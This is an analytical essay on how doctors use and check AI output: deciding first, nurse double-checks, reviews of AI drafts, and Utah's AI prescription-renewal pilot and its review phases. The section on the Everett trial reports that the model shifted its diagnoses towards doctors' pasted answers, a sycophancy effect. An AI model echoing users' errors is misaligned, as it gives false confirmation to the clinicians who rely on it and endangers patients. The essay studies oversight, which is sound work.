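The researchers also split participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort, and concluded that high scorers benefited more. The evidence for this is thin. When the AI was wrong, correct identification of the carbohydrate source rose from 8% to 29% among high scorers and nearly as much, from 9% to 26%, among the rest. The groups differed more clearly on the complete decision, where only high scorers improved significantly. Doctors may enjoy mental effort more than the average online worker, but they may not behave that way at the end of a night shift.

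### Diagnosis with the AI first or second

Written medical cases are a closer test. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues), 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed next steps. Two physicians scored the answers without knowing which workflow the doctors had used.

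The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In both workflows it gave its own analysis and could then produce a table of where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. Twenty-seven doctors got the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then kept or revised those answers.

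| Workflow | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be a rounded median.) Both workflows beat ordinary resources. The three-point gap between them could be chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of deciding first to 7.6 points in favour of showing the AI first. The trial had enough cases to detect a ten-point difference, so showing the AI first could still have a modest advantage, but any advantage to deciding first is likely to be very small.

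The score for ordinary resources comes from the answers the AI-second group gave before seeing the AI output. Part of that group's improvement may therefore come from looking at the case a second time rather than from the AI. The AI-first group did not get a second look and still scored at least as well.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The groups were almost identical on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The 8.9% difference is one of several secondary comparisons in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory, but it is the opposite of what anchoring theory predicts.

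One reason is surely that the AI was a good anchor. It scored 12 points higher than doctors did with ordinary resources, so doctors who moved towards its answer usually improved their own. Unlike the trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, this one included no planted errors, so doctors could not gain points by resisting bad advice. Among the doctors who decided first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. All but one of the falls were a single point out of four.

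Another reason is that the AI-second group may have received worse advice. Doctors in that group pasted in their own answers before the AI gave its opinion. The preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's. The researchers suspected that it was not doing this, and compared its output in 29 cases from each group with the doctors' first answers.

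| The AI's analysis included all of the doctor's | AI had not seen the doctor's answers | AI had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 3% of cases | 48% of cases |
| Next steps | 24% of cases | 52% of cases |

When the AI was given the doctors' answers, its own clearly shifted towards them. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users, which can result from training them on answers that people rate highly. If a doctor has the wrong diagnosis, an AI that repeats it is worse than no second opinion, because the doctor will take the agreement as confirmation. In about 10% of the AI-second cases, the AI also failed to display the comparison table that the workflow was meant to provide.

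A hospital can fix this fault and keep the AI-second order. The software can send the case to the AI before the doctor answers and hide the result until the doctor has finished. A second request can then compare the two sets of answers. This way the AI answers without seeing the doctor's answers, instead of being told to ignore them. Nobody knows whether AI-second would have matched or beaten AI-first in this trial with this design.

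The doctors who saw the AI's answer first did not accept everything in it, either. One corrected the AI's description of a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) as having a fever. Doctors who see the AI's answer first can still check it against the case, at least in a study where the facilitator has just reminded everyone that the AI makes mistakes.

Deciding first also took longer, with an average of 688 seconds per case in the AI-second group and 631 in the AI-first group, though the difference could be chance. Six doctors in the AI-second group, or one in seven, did not follow the procedure on every case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Without them, the group averaged 723 seconds, about a minute and a half (15%) longer per case than the AI-first group. These six were paid to take part in a supervised session. On a busy ward, more doctors would probably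 skip the first answer or type something just to reveal the AI's.

### When the AI gets worse

The strongest argument for deciding first is that it should protect patients when the AI is wrong, so a fair test needs an AI that is often wrong. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants in Germany listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

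The participants learned that the AI had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests. In the experiment, the researchers set its answers by hand so that it got steadily worse. It was correct on about 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none. In the last ten, the sound and the sound wave shown on screen also came from different recordings, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

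Half of the participants saw the AI's classification before they listened. The other half listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Half of the recordings in each set were normal, so guessing would give a score of about 50%.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last, and deciding first made no difference overall. In the last set, participants who decided first averaged 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first averaged 65%. Every AI answer in that set was wrong and there were only two choices, so the first group ended up agreeing with the AI 48% of the time and the second group 35%.

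That last gap is uncertain. Schlicker and colleagues found that the pattern across the four sets differed significantly between the groups, but this doesn't establish a significant difference in the last set. The averages and standard deviations they report give a 95% confidence interval for the difference in that set, from about 27 points in favour of seeing the AI first to 2 points in favour of deciding first. The result is good evidence that deciding first has no large benefit, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

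In the group that decided first, participants' accuracy at classifying heart sounds before seeing the AI output did not decline significantly over the four sets. But after seeing the output, they changed some correct answers to wrong ones, and in the last three sets their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones.

Schlicker and colleagues' tentative explanation is that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Confidence in their first answers had dropped significantly by the third set, while trust in the AI was not significantly lower until the fourth. By the end, average trust had fallen from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and confidence in the final answer from 3.39 to 3.04. These total declines are almost the same, so the explanation depends on which came first.

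If you are right 80% of the time and believe the system is right 96% of the time, then whenever you disagree, you are probably the one who is wrong. People who commit to an answer before seeing the system's repeatedly face this conclusion. Participants were not told the right answers, so they had no direct way to learn that the 96% figure no longer held. Giving way to the system was reasonable given the false information they had.

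Only three people in each group mentioned the system's declining reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 42% of the AI-first group and 33% of the other group said it had become less reliable.

The sets always came in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the decline, and it may have been worse for those who had to give two answers for each recording. The mismatch between sound and picture appeared only in the last set, along with the AI's total failure, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A real doctor would also have the patient's symptoms and other tests to go on, and few hospital systems would fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline would be harder to notice, although it would give a doctor more chances to find out how earlier patients had fared.

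In the first set, the AI was right 90% of the time, but the people using it averaged 81%, so they would have done better by always following it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for human oversight: people with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Their participants missed the first standard while the AI performed well and the second once it performed poorly.

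### Showing similar cases instead of an answer

If doctors give up correct answers when the AI disagrees, one remedy is to withhold the AI's answer. Cabitza's group in Milan tried this with spinal X-rays in *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024). Sixteen orthopaedists each looked at 18 X-rays and recorded whether they saw a fracture. The system then showed them three similar X-rays from past patients whose diagnoses were known. Two had the diagnosis the doctor had given and one had the opposite diagnosis, which could prompt the doctor to consider whether they were wrong. The doctor then gave a final diagnosis.

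Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The paper also reports a significant benefit on a measure based on odds ratios, but the published counts give an odds ratio of about 1.14, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.71 that includes 1, meaning no effect.

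The examples did little harm, but 50 of the original 61 errors remained. Some examples were misleading. A spine with a hard-to-see fracture looks much like a healthy one on an X-ray, so the most similar past cases may well be healthy. In one such case, the system retrieved mostly X-rays without fractures, which would tend to reassure a doctor who had missed the injury.

Six of the ten specialists became more accurate with the examples, but none of the six residents did, even though the residents rated the examples as more useful. The residents had been more accurate to begin with, possibly because they took the exercise more seriously and spent more time on it. With so few doctors, these comparisons are only suggestive, but they are another reason not to judge a workflow by how helpful its users say it is.

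Every doctor in this study decided first, so it can't show whether the order matters. Two earlier experiments from Cabitza's group compared the orders, one with 12 radiologists reading knee scans and the other with 44 people of varying expertise reading heart tracings (ECGs). Accuracy was higher when participants saw the AI's advice before deciding. In another study, the group showed 16 orthopaedists the AI's advice, followed by two similar cases, one that the AI had classified correctly and one that it had got wrong, to make them consider whether to trust the AI this time. Their accuracy fell slightly, although the change was not significant, and some experienced doctors abandoned correct answers.

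Simply prompting doctors to doubt therefore seems no more reliable than making them commit to a decision first. When they disagree with the AI, they need information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A similar X-ray provides this only if the resemblance is relevant to the diagnosis. If the AI used an older kidney result, showing this morning's result beside it provides that information directly.

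### Does deciding first preserve skill?

A hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy today if deciding first kept its doctors able to work competently when the AI fails. This argument holds only if using AI erodes skill and deciding first prevents that erosion.

The main evidence for the first part is the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which unaided detection of adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A change in the mix of patients could explain the whole fall only if it was fairly large. For example, if doctors hypothetically found adenomas in 35% of higher-risk patients and 15% of lower-risk patients, the higher-risk share would have to fall from 67% to 37% to produce the whole decline. A smaller change, combined with heavier workloads or chance, could still explain a good part of it.

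Even if AI caused the fall, lost skill is only one possible reason. A doctor used to a system that marks suspicious growths may search less carefully on a day without it. This lapse of attention might disappear after a few sessions without AI. Losing the ability to recognise an adenoma would be far more serious and take longer to repair. Detection rates from one short period can't distinguish the two, but testing the same doctors again after a few weeks without AI could.

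The claim that deciding first preserves clinicians' skills has even less support. Neither Everett and colleagues nor Schlicker and colleagues followed their participants over time to test this, and the colonoscopy study compared periods before and after AI was introduced, not two ways of using it. Schlicker and colleagues say only that independent assessments may help preserve diagnostic skills. Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that the idea that AI erodes skill still needs strong confirmation, but argue that a cautious approach should assume it is true until shown otherwise.

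If deciding first lowers accuracy while the AI is working well, today's patients get worse care for the sake of a benefit that may never arrive. The size of that benefit also depends on feedback, because practice improves skill mostly when feedback comes with it, and a doctor who decides first gets immediate feedback only from the AI. Disagreements with a good AI could be excellent training, but a bad AI would lead doctors to distrust their own correct answers, which is roughly what happened to the people listening to heart sounds.

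The argument for deciding first is stronger for trainees than for specialists. A specialist has a skill to maintain, but a resident who has always seen the AI's answer first may never acquire it. A teaching hospital could reasonably require residents to decide first on some cases, then show them both the AI's diagnosis and the confirmed one. For specialists, it may be enough to work without AI for about one session in ten, which would take much less time than adding a step to every case. How much practice a doctor needs is unknown. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning doctors to decide either before or after seeing the AI's answer for a year, then testing them all without AI.

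### When the step is worth its time

How much time deciding first adds depends on what the doctor would otherwise have done. A doctor prescribing enoxaparin has to think about the dose anyway, so entering a number before the AI shows one takes only a few seconds. A radiologist whose AI handles the easy scans would have to go back to reading every scan, and most of the 44% saving in reading workload in the Swedish breast screening trial could disappear. At the extra 1 to 1.5 minutes per case seen with the written cases, a doctor with 20 patients would spend about 20 to 30 more minutes.

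The benefit is greatest when the doctor knows something that the AI does not. For example, the AI may have used an old test result, or the patient may look much sicker than the notes suggest. The doctor's first answer then contains information that would otherwise be lost, and the AI's average accuracy is a poor guide to who is right. If the doctor and the AI have the same written facts and the AI interprets them better, deciding first does little except let the doctor make errors that the AI then corrects.

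The system must then make use of any disagreement between the clinician and the AI. In the heart-sound experiment, disagreement only gave people an opportunity to back down. In Liu and Wu's study, physicians also gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and those who got a cue about responsibility when the two differed were more accurate than those who did not. For the enoxaparin order, the screen could show the doctor's dose, the AI's dose, and the kidney result behind each. If the doctor still cannot tell which is right, the pharmacist can review both. A workflow that reveals the AI's answer beside a button marked "change mine" is likely to combine the disadvantages of deciding before seeing the AI's answer with those of deciding after.

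Recorded first answers may help the hospital more than the doctor who gives them. Suppose doctors classify heart sounds correctly 80% of the time, and the AI declines as it did in the experiment.

| Accuracy of the AI | Expected share of cases where doctor and AI disagree |
|---|---|
| 90% | 26% |
| 60% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 80% |

Someone monitoring this disagreement rate across a whole department would see it rise long before most individual doctors suspected a problem. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions because they can monitor many cases at once. The rise is harder to see when doctors view the AI's output first, because their answers move towards the AI's and hide some of the disagreement. A hospital can track the trend by collecting first answers for a random sample of cases. Sampling 5% of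 4,000 cases a month gives 200 answers, enough to distinguish a disagreement rate of 26% from one of 44% within the month. The AI has to finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer, because a sycophantic system would otherwise agree with the doctors and appear to be working perfectly.

In everyday use, deciding before seeing the AI's answer makes sense when the decision is short and specific, the doctor can make it from their own assessment of the patient or the latest results, and a mistake would be serious. Examples include choosing a drug dose and judging whether a patient needs intensive care. It usually doesn't make sense for a full list of possible diagnoses with supporting evidence, because writing the list takes minutes and a good AI will often improve it whether the doctor sees the AI's answer before or after writing. In an emergency, a doctor who is stuck should be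 able to see the AI's answer immediately, because having to type a guess first would delay treatment and record a judgement the doctor had not really made.

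## Do required reviews catch the AI's errors?

Required reviews catch some of an AI system's errors, but a doctor who reads a draft and signs it will miss many of them. Hospitals had a similar problem long before AI, when they began requiring two nurses to check a medicine. Both nurses usually looked, but the second rarely worked out the answer independently, and researchers have struggled to find a benefit. Recent studies of doctors reviewing AI drafts and diagnoses raise similar doubts.

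### What a reviewer needs

To stop the order for 80 mg of enoxaparin twice a day, the pharmacist who receives it needs this morning's kidney result, because the AI's summary quotes the old one. They need a minute or two to open the chart, and they have to know what the result means for the dose. They also need the power to hold the order and enough standing to tell a senior doctor that it is wrong. Wrong orders have to turn up often enough that the pharmacist still expects to find one.

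A rule that a pharmacist must review every AI-proposed order only gives the pharmacist the power to hold the order. Catching errors also requires time, which depends on staffing, and independent information, which depends on what the screen shows. Adding a second reviewer does not help much if both read the same summary.

### Two nurses and one syringe

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the practice, a check is independent when the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order before going over the first nurse's check. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals the answer, for example by holding up the syringe and saying "eighty of enoxaparin, all right?"

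For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts to find errors.

| | Double check mandatory | Double check optional |
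|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent checks | 36 (1.0%) | |
| Primed checks | 3,296 (92.5%) | |
| All double checks | 3,332 (93.5%) | 416 (26%) |
| Odds ratio for an error with a double check (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

In one study, nurses nearly always did the mandatory checks, but these made no clear difference to errors. When nurses chose to check, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps nurses choose to check when they notice an unfamiliar drug or an odd dose, and so check more carefully. But the study was observational, and nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful in general.

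The mandatory result is also weaker evidence against double-checking than it looks. The comparison group was small, with only 231 of those doses having an incomplete check or none, and the interval includes a 35% reduction in the odds of an error. The study had only 36 independent checks, far too few to judge whether independent checking works. It does show that a rule requiring double checks produced almost no independent ones. At an average of 6.4 minutes each, the 3,332 mandatory checks took about 355 hours.

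*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's units, describes how this happens. Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, but staff were short of time and a primed check satisfied the rule. Some nurses also thought many medicines didn't need an independent second check, because they already knew the drug and the patient. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is usually true, but the same reasoning leads to a wrong enoxaparin dose when the patient's kidneys have got worse since Wednesday. One nurse said managers refused to drop the two-nurse rule even for medicines taken by mouth.

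The wider evidence is thin. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and rated three as good. Westbrook also co-wrote this review. In one of the good studies, on adult wards in Finland, the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. An older randomised trial on three geriatric wards found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 without. But the trial probably missed most errors because it relied on charts and incident reports. Observers who watch nurses directly tend to find errors in 20 to 25% of doses.

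Another good study was a simulation in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug for 43 pairs of nurses. Single checks caught the wrong dose 9% of the time and double checks 33%. For the wrong drug, the figures were 54% and 100%. The nurses double-checked insulin but single-checked midazolam, a sedative, so some of the difference between single and double checks may reflect extra care with insulin. Still, two nurses caught a wrong drug much more often than a wrong dose, probably because the name is on the label and the right dose has to be worked out. Koyama and colleagues also describe junior nurses in this simulation who had the information to correct a senior colleague but did not because they lacked the standing.

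The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, agreed that good studies were lacking but objected to concluding that hospitals should give up the practice. The two positions are compatible, because a hospital can doubt that primed checks on every dose are worth 107 hours per 1,000 doses and still want independent checks for its most dangerous drugs. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, offers some support for this selective approach. It found that checks during preparation detected errors better when units limited them to high-alert drugs. However, the units chose their own policies, so other differences between them may explain the result.

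Nurses and doctors may not know what an independent check involves, or may skip most of it even when researchers are watching. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving an opioid, participants performed a median of one of the seven parts of the double check. The most common part was checking the dosage, which 48% did. Participants still spotted or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, so their own attention apparently helped more than the formal procedure.

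A doctor who reviews an AI draft does a primed check by default, because the AI's answer is already on the screen, often with a reason attached. Unlike the second nurse, the doctor may also have no separate order to compare the answer with.

### Messages and visit notes

Many primary care doctors now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave primary care doctors such drafts, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. Those drafts would have reached patients with the errors still in them.

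Doctors may take less care in a simulation because no patient will read the reply, or more care because researchers are studying them. The result is bad enough to indicate a serious problem even after allowing for either bias. Omissions are especially hard to catch in a fluent message because nothing in the text looks wrong. For example, a reply to a patient with chest pain may be polite and accurate but leave out the advice to call an ambulance.

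Careful review also uses up the time that the drafts are supposed to save. A Dartmouth-led analysis, presented in 2026, covered more than 146,000 message conversations in primary care. According to an account from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, AI drafts did not consistently reduce clinicians' documentation work and in some cases could add editing. A hospital that judges such a tool by the minutes it saves may therefore reward the doctors who edit least.

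An "ambient scribe" listens to a visit and writes the note. Reviewing that note is a different task because the doctor was in the room and can check it against their own memory. A doctor who signs the morning's notes at seven in the evening remembers much less. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* also mentions a worry, shared by insurers and regulators, that scribes may inflate bills by documenting more diagnoses. Doctors have little reason to look for extra diagnoses that raise the clinic's income, so review may be least likely to catch those errors.

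### Wrong diagnoses during a consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a tool that suggests possible diagnoses while the doctor is still talking to the patient. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The tool produced suggestions in all of them, but the doctors saw those suggestions in only 140, chosen at random.

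The tool helped overall. After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations where the doctor could see the software's suggestions and 62.3% of those where the suggestions were hidden. But the researchers had deliberately picked difficult cases, and the software's leading suggestion was wrong in more than a third of them. The consultations with hidden suggestions can be used to estimate how often doctors would have agreed with the software anyway.

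| The software's leading suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when hidden | Matched it when visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Seeing the AI's suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and 17 points when it was wrong. By these figures, the doctors hardly distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. However, the increase for wrong suggestions could be due to chance (17.0 points after adjustment, 95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8).

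When the AI's wrong diagnosis was hidden, doctors still arrived at it 40% of the time, because the symptoms that misled them also led the software to the wrong answer. No change to the screen can prevent these shared errors. Even if a hospital paid a second doctor to diagnose every one of these patients without seeing the AI's answer, these figures suggest that doctor would disagree with only about 60% of the AI's mistakes. Easier cases would probably have fewer shared errors.

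On the easiest quarter of cases, doctors were about 8 points less accurate with the tool than without it, though this was one of several exploratory comparisons. The doctors could not look anything up in either condition, so the comparison favours the tool. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the tool, and the doctors rated their satisfaction at 4.46 out of 5. One of the three authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool.

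### Medication changes and the pharmacist

Pharmacists are better placed than most reviewers to catch an AI's medication error because their training differs from the doctor's, they can look up the laboratory results themselves, and they can refuse to release the drug. These advantages shrink if the AI's proposal arrives with a confident rationale and the doctor's signature. In the enoxaparin case, the pharmacist would do better to use the order and this morning's kidney result to decide whether the dose is right before seeing the AI's reasoning.

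A language model might also help by screening prescriptions before the pharmacist sees them. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems, and a model scored a point only if it identified a problem and gave the right reason.

| Type of problem | Lowest model | Highest model |
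|---|---|---|
| All 270 | 45% | 70% |
| Wrong dose or usage | 45% | 79% |
| Drug interaction | 30% | 73% |
| Contraindication | 52% | 82% |
| Drug does not fit the diagnosis | 17% | 59% |

GPT-4o mini, a small and by then old model, had the lowest overall score, so the strongest systems of 2026 would probably do better. The main measure also ignored false alarms, so a model that flagged every feature of every prescription could have scored very well even though pharmacists would have found it useless.

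If pharmacists look only at what the model flags, every problem it misses reaches the patient. With the best model in the test, that would be 30 of every 100 problems. Pharmacists could instead check everything and use the model as an extra reader. Suppose a pharmacist working alone finds 70 of 100 problems, and so does the model. If their misses are unrelated, together they find 91. The gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same problems, or if the pharmacist checks less carefully when the model has flagged nothing, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done.

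The models also depended on what somebody typed into the prompt, which listed the patient's sex, age and diagnosis, a few notes, and the prescription. They could have caught the enoxaparin error only if the notes included the kidney result. A fixed rule can read that result directly from the laboratory system.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing what happens when doctors review an AI's prescribing closely at first and less closely over time. The company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. State and federal law do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

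The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, recent illness and blood tests. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case to a doctor. It cannot start a patient on a new drug or change a dose. The roughly 190 drugs it can renew do not include controlled substances or injections.

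| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy gets it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Only phase one is strictly friction, because it alone requires a doctor to act before the prescription takes effect. Phase two might catch a mistake in time to phone the patient, but it mainly measures how well the system works.

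Accounts of the phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the initial quota as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. The difference in the quota matters a great deal because only five of the listed drugs are anticoagulants or antiplatelet drugs, which can cause serious bleeding. A quota of 250 patients in total could be filled by people taking blood pressure pills and allergy tablets before doctors had reviewed more than a handful of patients on these five.

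Seven months after the programme began, it was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. Scaled to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information | 65 |
| Neither of two doctors approved on the information available | about 22 |
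| AI escalated the case to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor thought the escalation overly cautious | 87 |

Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or 97% if approval by either of two doctors is enough. Second doctors reviewed only the cases in which the first had not approved the renewal, so their reviews could only raise the agreement rate. If they had also rechecked a sample of the approvals, they would probably have questioned some of those.

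The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a drug and the database did not list it, the AI and the doctor would both miss it. The first doctors' requests for more information, such as laboratory results, suggest that some of them found the AI's information incomplete. The state has begun an independent review, which could help if its reviewers have more information than the AI had.

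In May the state's AI office considered whether the programme should require access to the patient's ordinary health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of such access with the information that clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, because clinicians often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient, as Doctronic's proposal points out. An AI that asks eight sets of questions may well be more thorough than a busy doctor who clicks "approve". But the comparison would be a weak defence if the AI and the doctor approve the same bad renewals.

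Suppose the woman with the clot in her lung goes home on apixaban, an anticoagulant tablet on Utah's list. After three months or so, her doctor would normally reconsider whether she should stop the drug, continue it, or take less. If she asks the AI for a renewal instead, she may report that she is taking the right tablet at the usual dose and has had no bleeding. A reviewer who checks those answers could find no error and approve a drug she no longer needs. The agreement limits the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician, so someone should eventually reconsider her treatment.

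The Utah Medical Licensing Board made a similar objection in an April 2026 letter asking the state to suspend the programme. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It also argued that renewals require a clinician to reassess the patient, as TechTarget reports in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That reason applies only during phase one. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

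### Is vigilance a safeguard?

Adler-Milstein and colleagues argued in 2024 that clinicians' vigilance is a weak safeguard against AI errors. The calculations in the table support their argument. They are based on the assumptions that a review takes 30 seconds and that reviewers catch a third of errors, as the doctors did with the faulty message drafts.

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Reviews per error caught | Reviewer time per error caught |
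|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 30 minutes |
| 1% | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 25 hours |

At the lowest error rate, a doctor who reviews 50 outputs a day would catch one error every 60 working days. Few people could stay attentive for that long, so doctors would probably catch less than a third of the errors, and the last row is likely optimistic. As the AI improves, review becomes harder to do well and harder to justify, although fewer patients are harmed.

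Defenders of review reply that, besides catching errors, it makes somebody responsible. A patient harmed by a wrong prescription can ask a named doctor why they approved it, and a doctor who knows this may refuse to use a bad tool. Utah's agreement weakens this argument because a doctor can be the named prescriber without looking at the renewal. The state has promised not to take licensing action against a doctor who only lent their name in this way. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the system, but the legal scholar Michelle Mello considers the contract murky about the company's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget.

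Responsibility can also make review worse. If a doctor has 30 seconds and only the AI's summary, holding them responsible means blaming them for errors they had little chance of seeing. It may also let the hospital and the vendor feel that someone else has dealt with the risk.

The more persuasive reply is that a clinician can supply context. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that patients who come in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician then works out whether the drug is the cause. Seeing the patient has a real advantage here over reading the AI's record of a questionnaire, which will include the rash only if the patient reported it and the AI wrote it down. The argument therefore supports visits, phone calls and access to the full chart much more than it supports requiring another clinician to sign off.

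### Everything, a sample, or less over time

Suppose a health system has an AI that drafts 10,000 renewals a month, and 1% of them are wrong. The health system could have doctors spend a minute on each draft, or ten minutes on a random 5% with the full chart open. Suppose also that the quick review catches an error a third of the time and the careful one catches it 80% of the time.

| | Quick review of everything | Careful review of 5% |
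|---|---|---|
| Doctors' time | 167 hours | 83 hours |
| Wrong renewals found | 33 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| What the system learns | Little about the 67 it missed | An error rate of very roughly 0.2% to 2% |

Reviewing everything stops far more errors that month than sampling does. Sampling is worthwhile only if somebody acts on the results. If the four errors share a cause, and fixing it removes half of all the wrong renewals, sampling prevents 50 errors a month from then on. If nobody fixes anything, the other 96 patients get a wrong renewal and the hospital has only a record of the problem. Sampling is therefore sensible for minor or reversible errors, but a poor choice where a single mistake could kill someone.

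Tapering is meant to combine the benefits of both by having doctors review every renewal while the AI is unproven and only a sample later. But rare errors may not appear in the early reviews. If doctors review 250 patients and find no dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing among the first 250 patients and a 29% chance of not appearing among the first 1,250. In phase three, with 1,000 renewals a month and a 5 to 10% sample, doctors would see such an error about once every 10 to 20 months.

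The evidence also becomes outdated as the system changes. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious, and the company hopes to add drugs later. The state's AI office says it is in no hurry to reduce the caution. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool substantially after its first approval without facing the same scrutiny again. A taper should therefore apply to one version of the system and one group of drugs. Full review should resume for the affected cases when the company changes the model, loosens a threshold or adds a class of drug, or when pharmacists send back more renewals. Utah's pharmacists can send renewals back because each AI renewal carries a label and they may escalate any of them to a doctor.

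Agreement between the doctor and the AI is a risky measure for deciding when to relax review. High agreement, like a low override rate, can mean either that the AI is good or that reviewers have stopped looking. The doctors who missed two thirds of the faulty messages would have had a high agreement rate, which would have seemed to justify reviewing fewer messages. A programme like Utah's could separate the two explanations by having doctors decide a random share of renewals from the patient's chart before they see the AI's recommendation. If agreement stays near 91%, the case for relaxing review is much better. If it drops to 75%, the earlier figure was high partly because doctors readily approve what they are shown.

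## What happens when the law makes a check compulsory?

A legislature can make every doctor in a state carry out a check, but that check is then much harder to change than one a hospital imposed on itself. Kentucky, for example, made doctors look up patients' prescription histories before prescribing opioids. Prescribing fell, though probably more because of the extra work than because of what doctors learned. Congress ordered a similar check before expensive scans of Medicare patients, and the agency that runs Medicare gave up enforcing it after nearly ten years.

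The main EU and US rules on clinical AI require that a person reviews the output or is able to, but they don't require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

### Kentucky's opioid database

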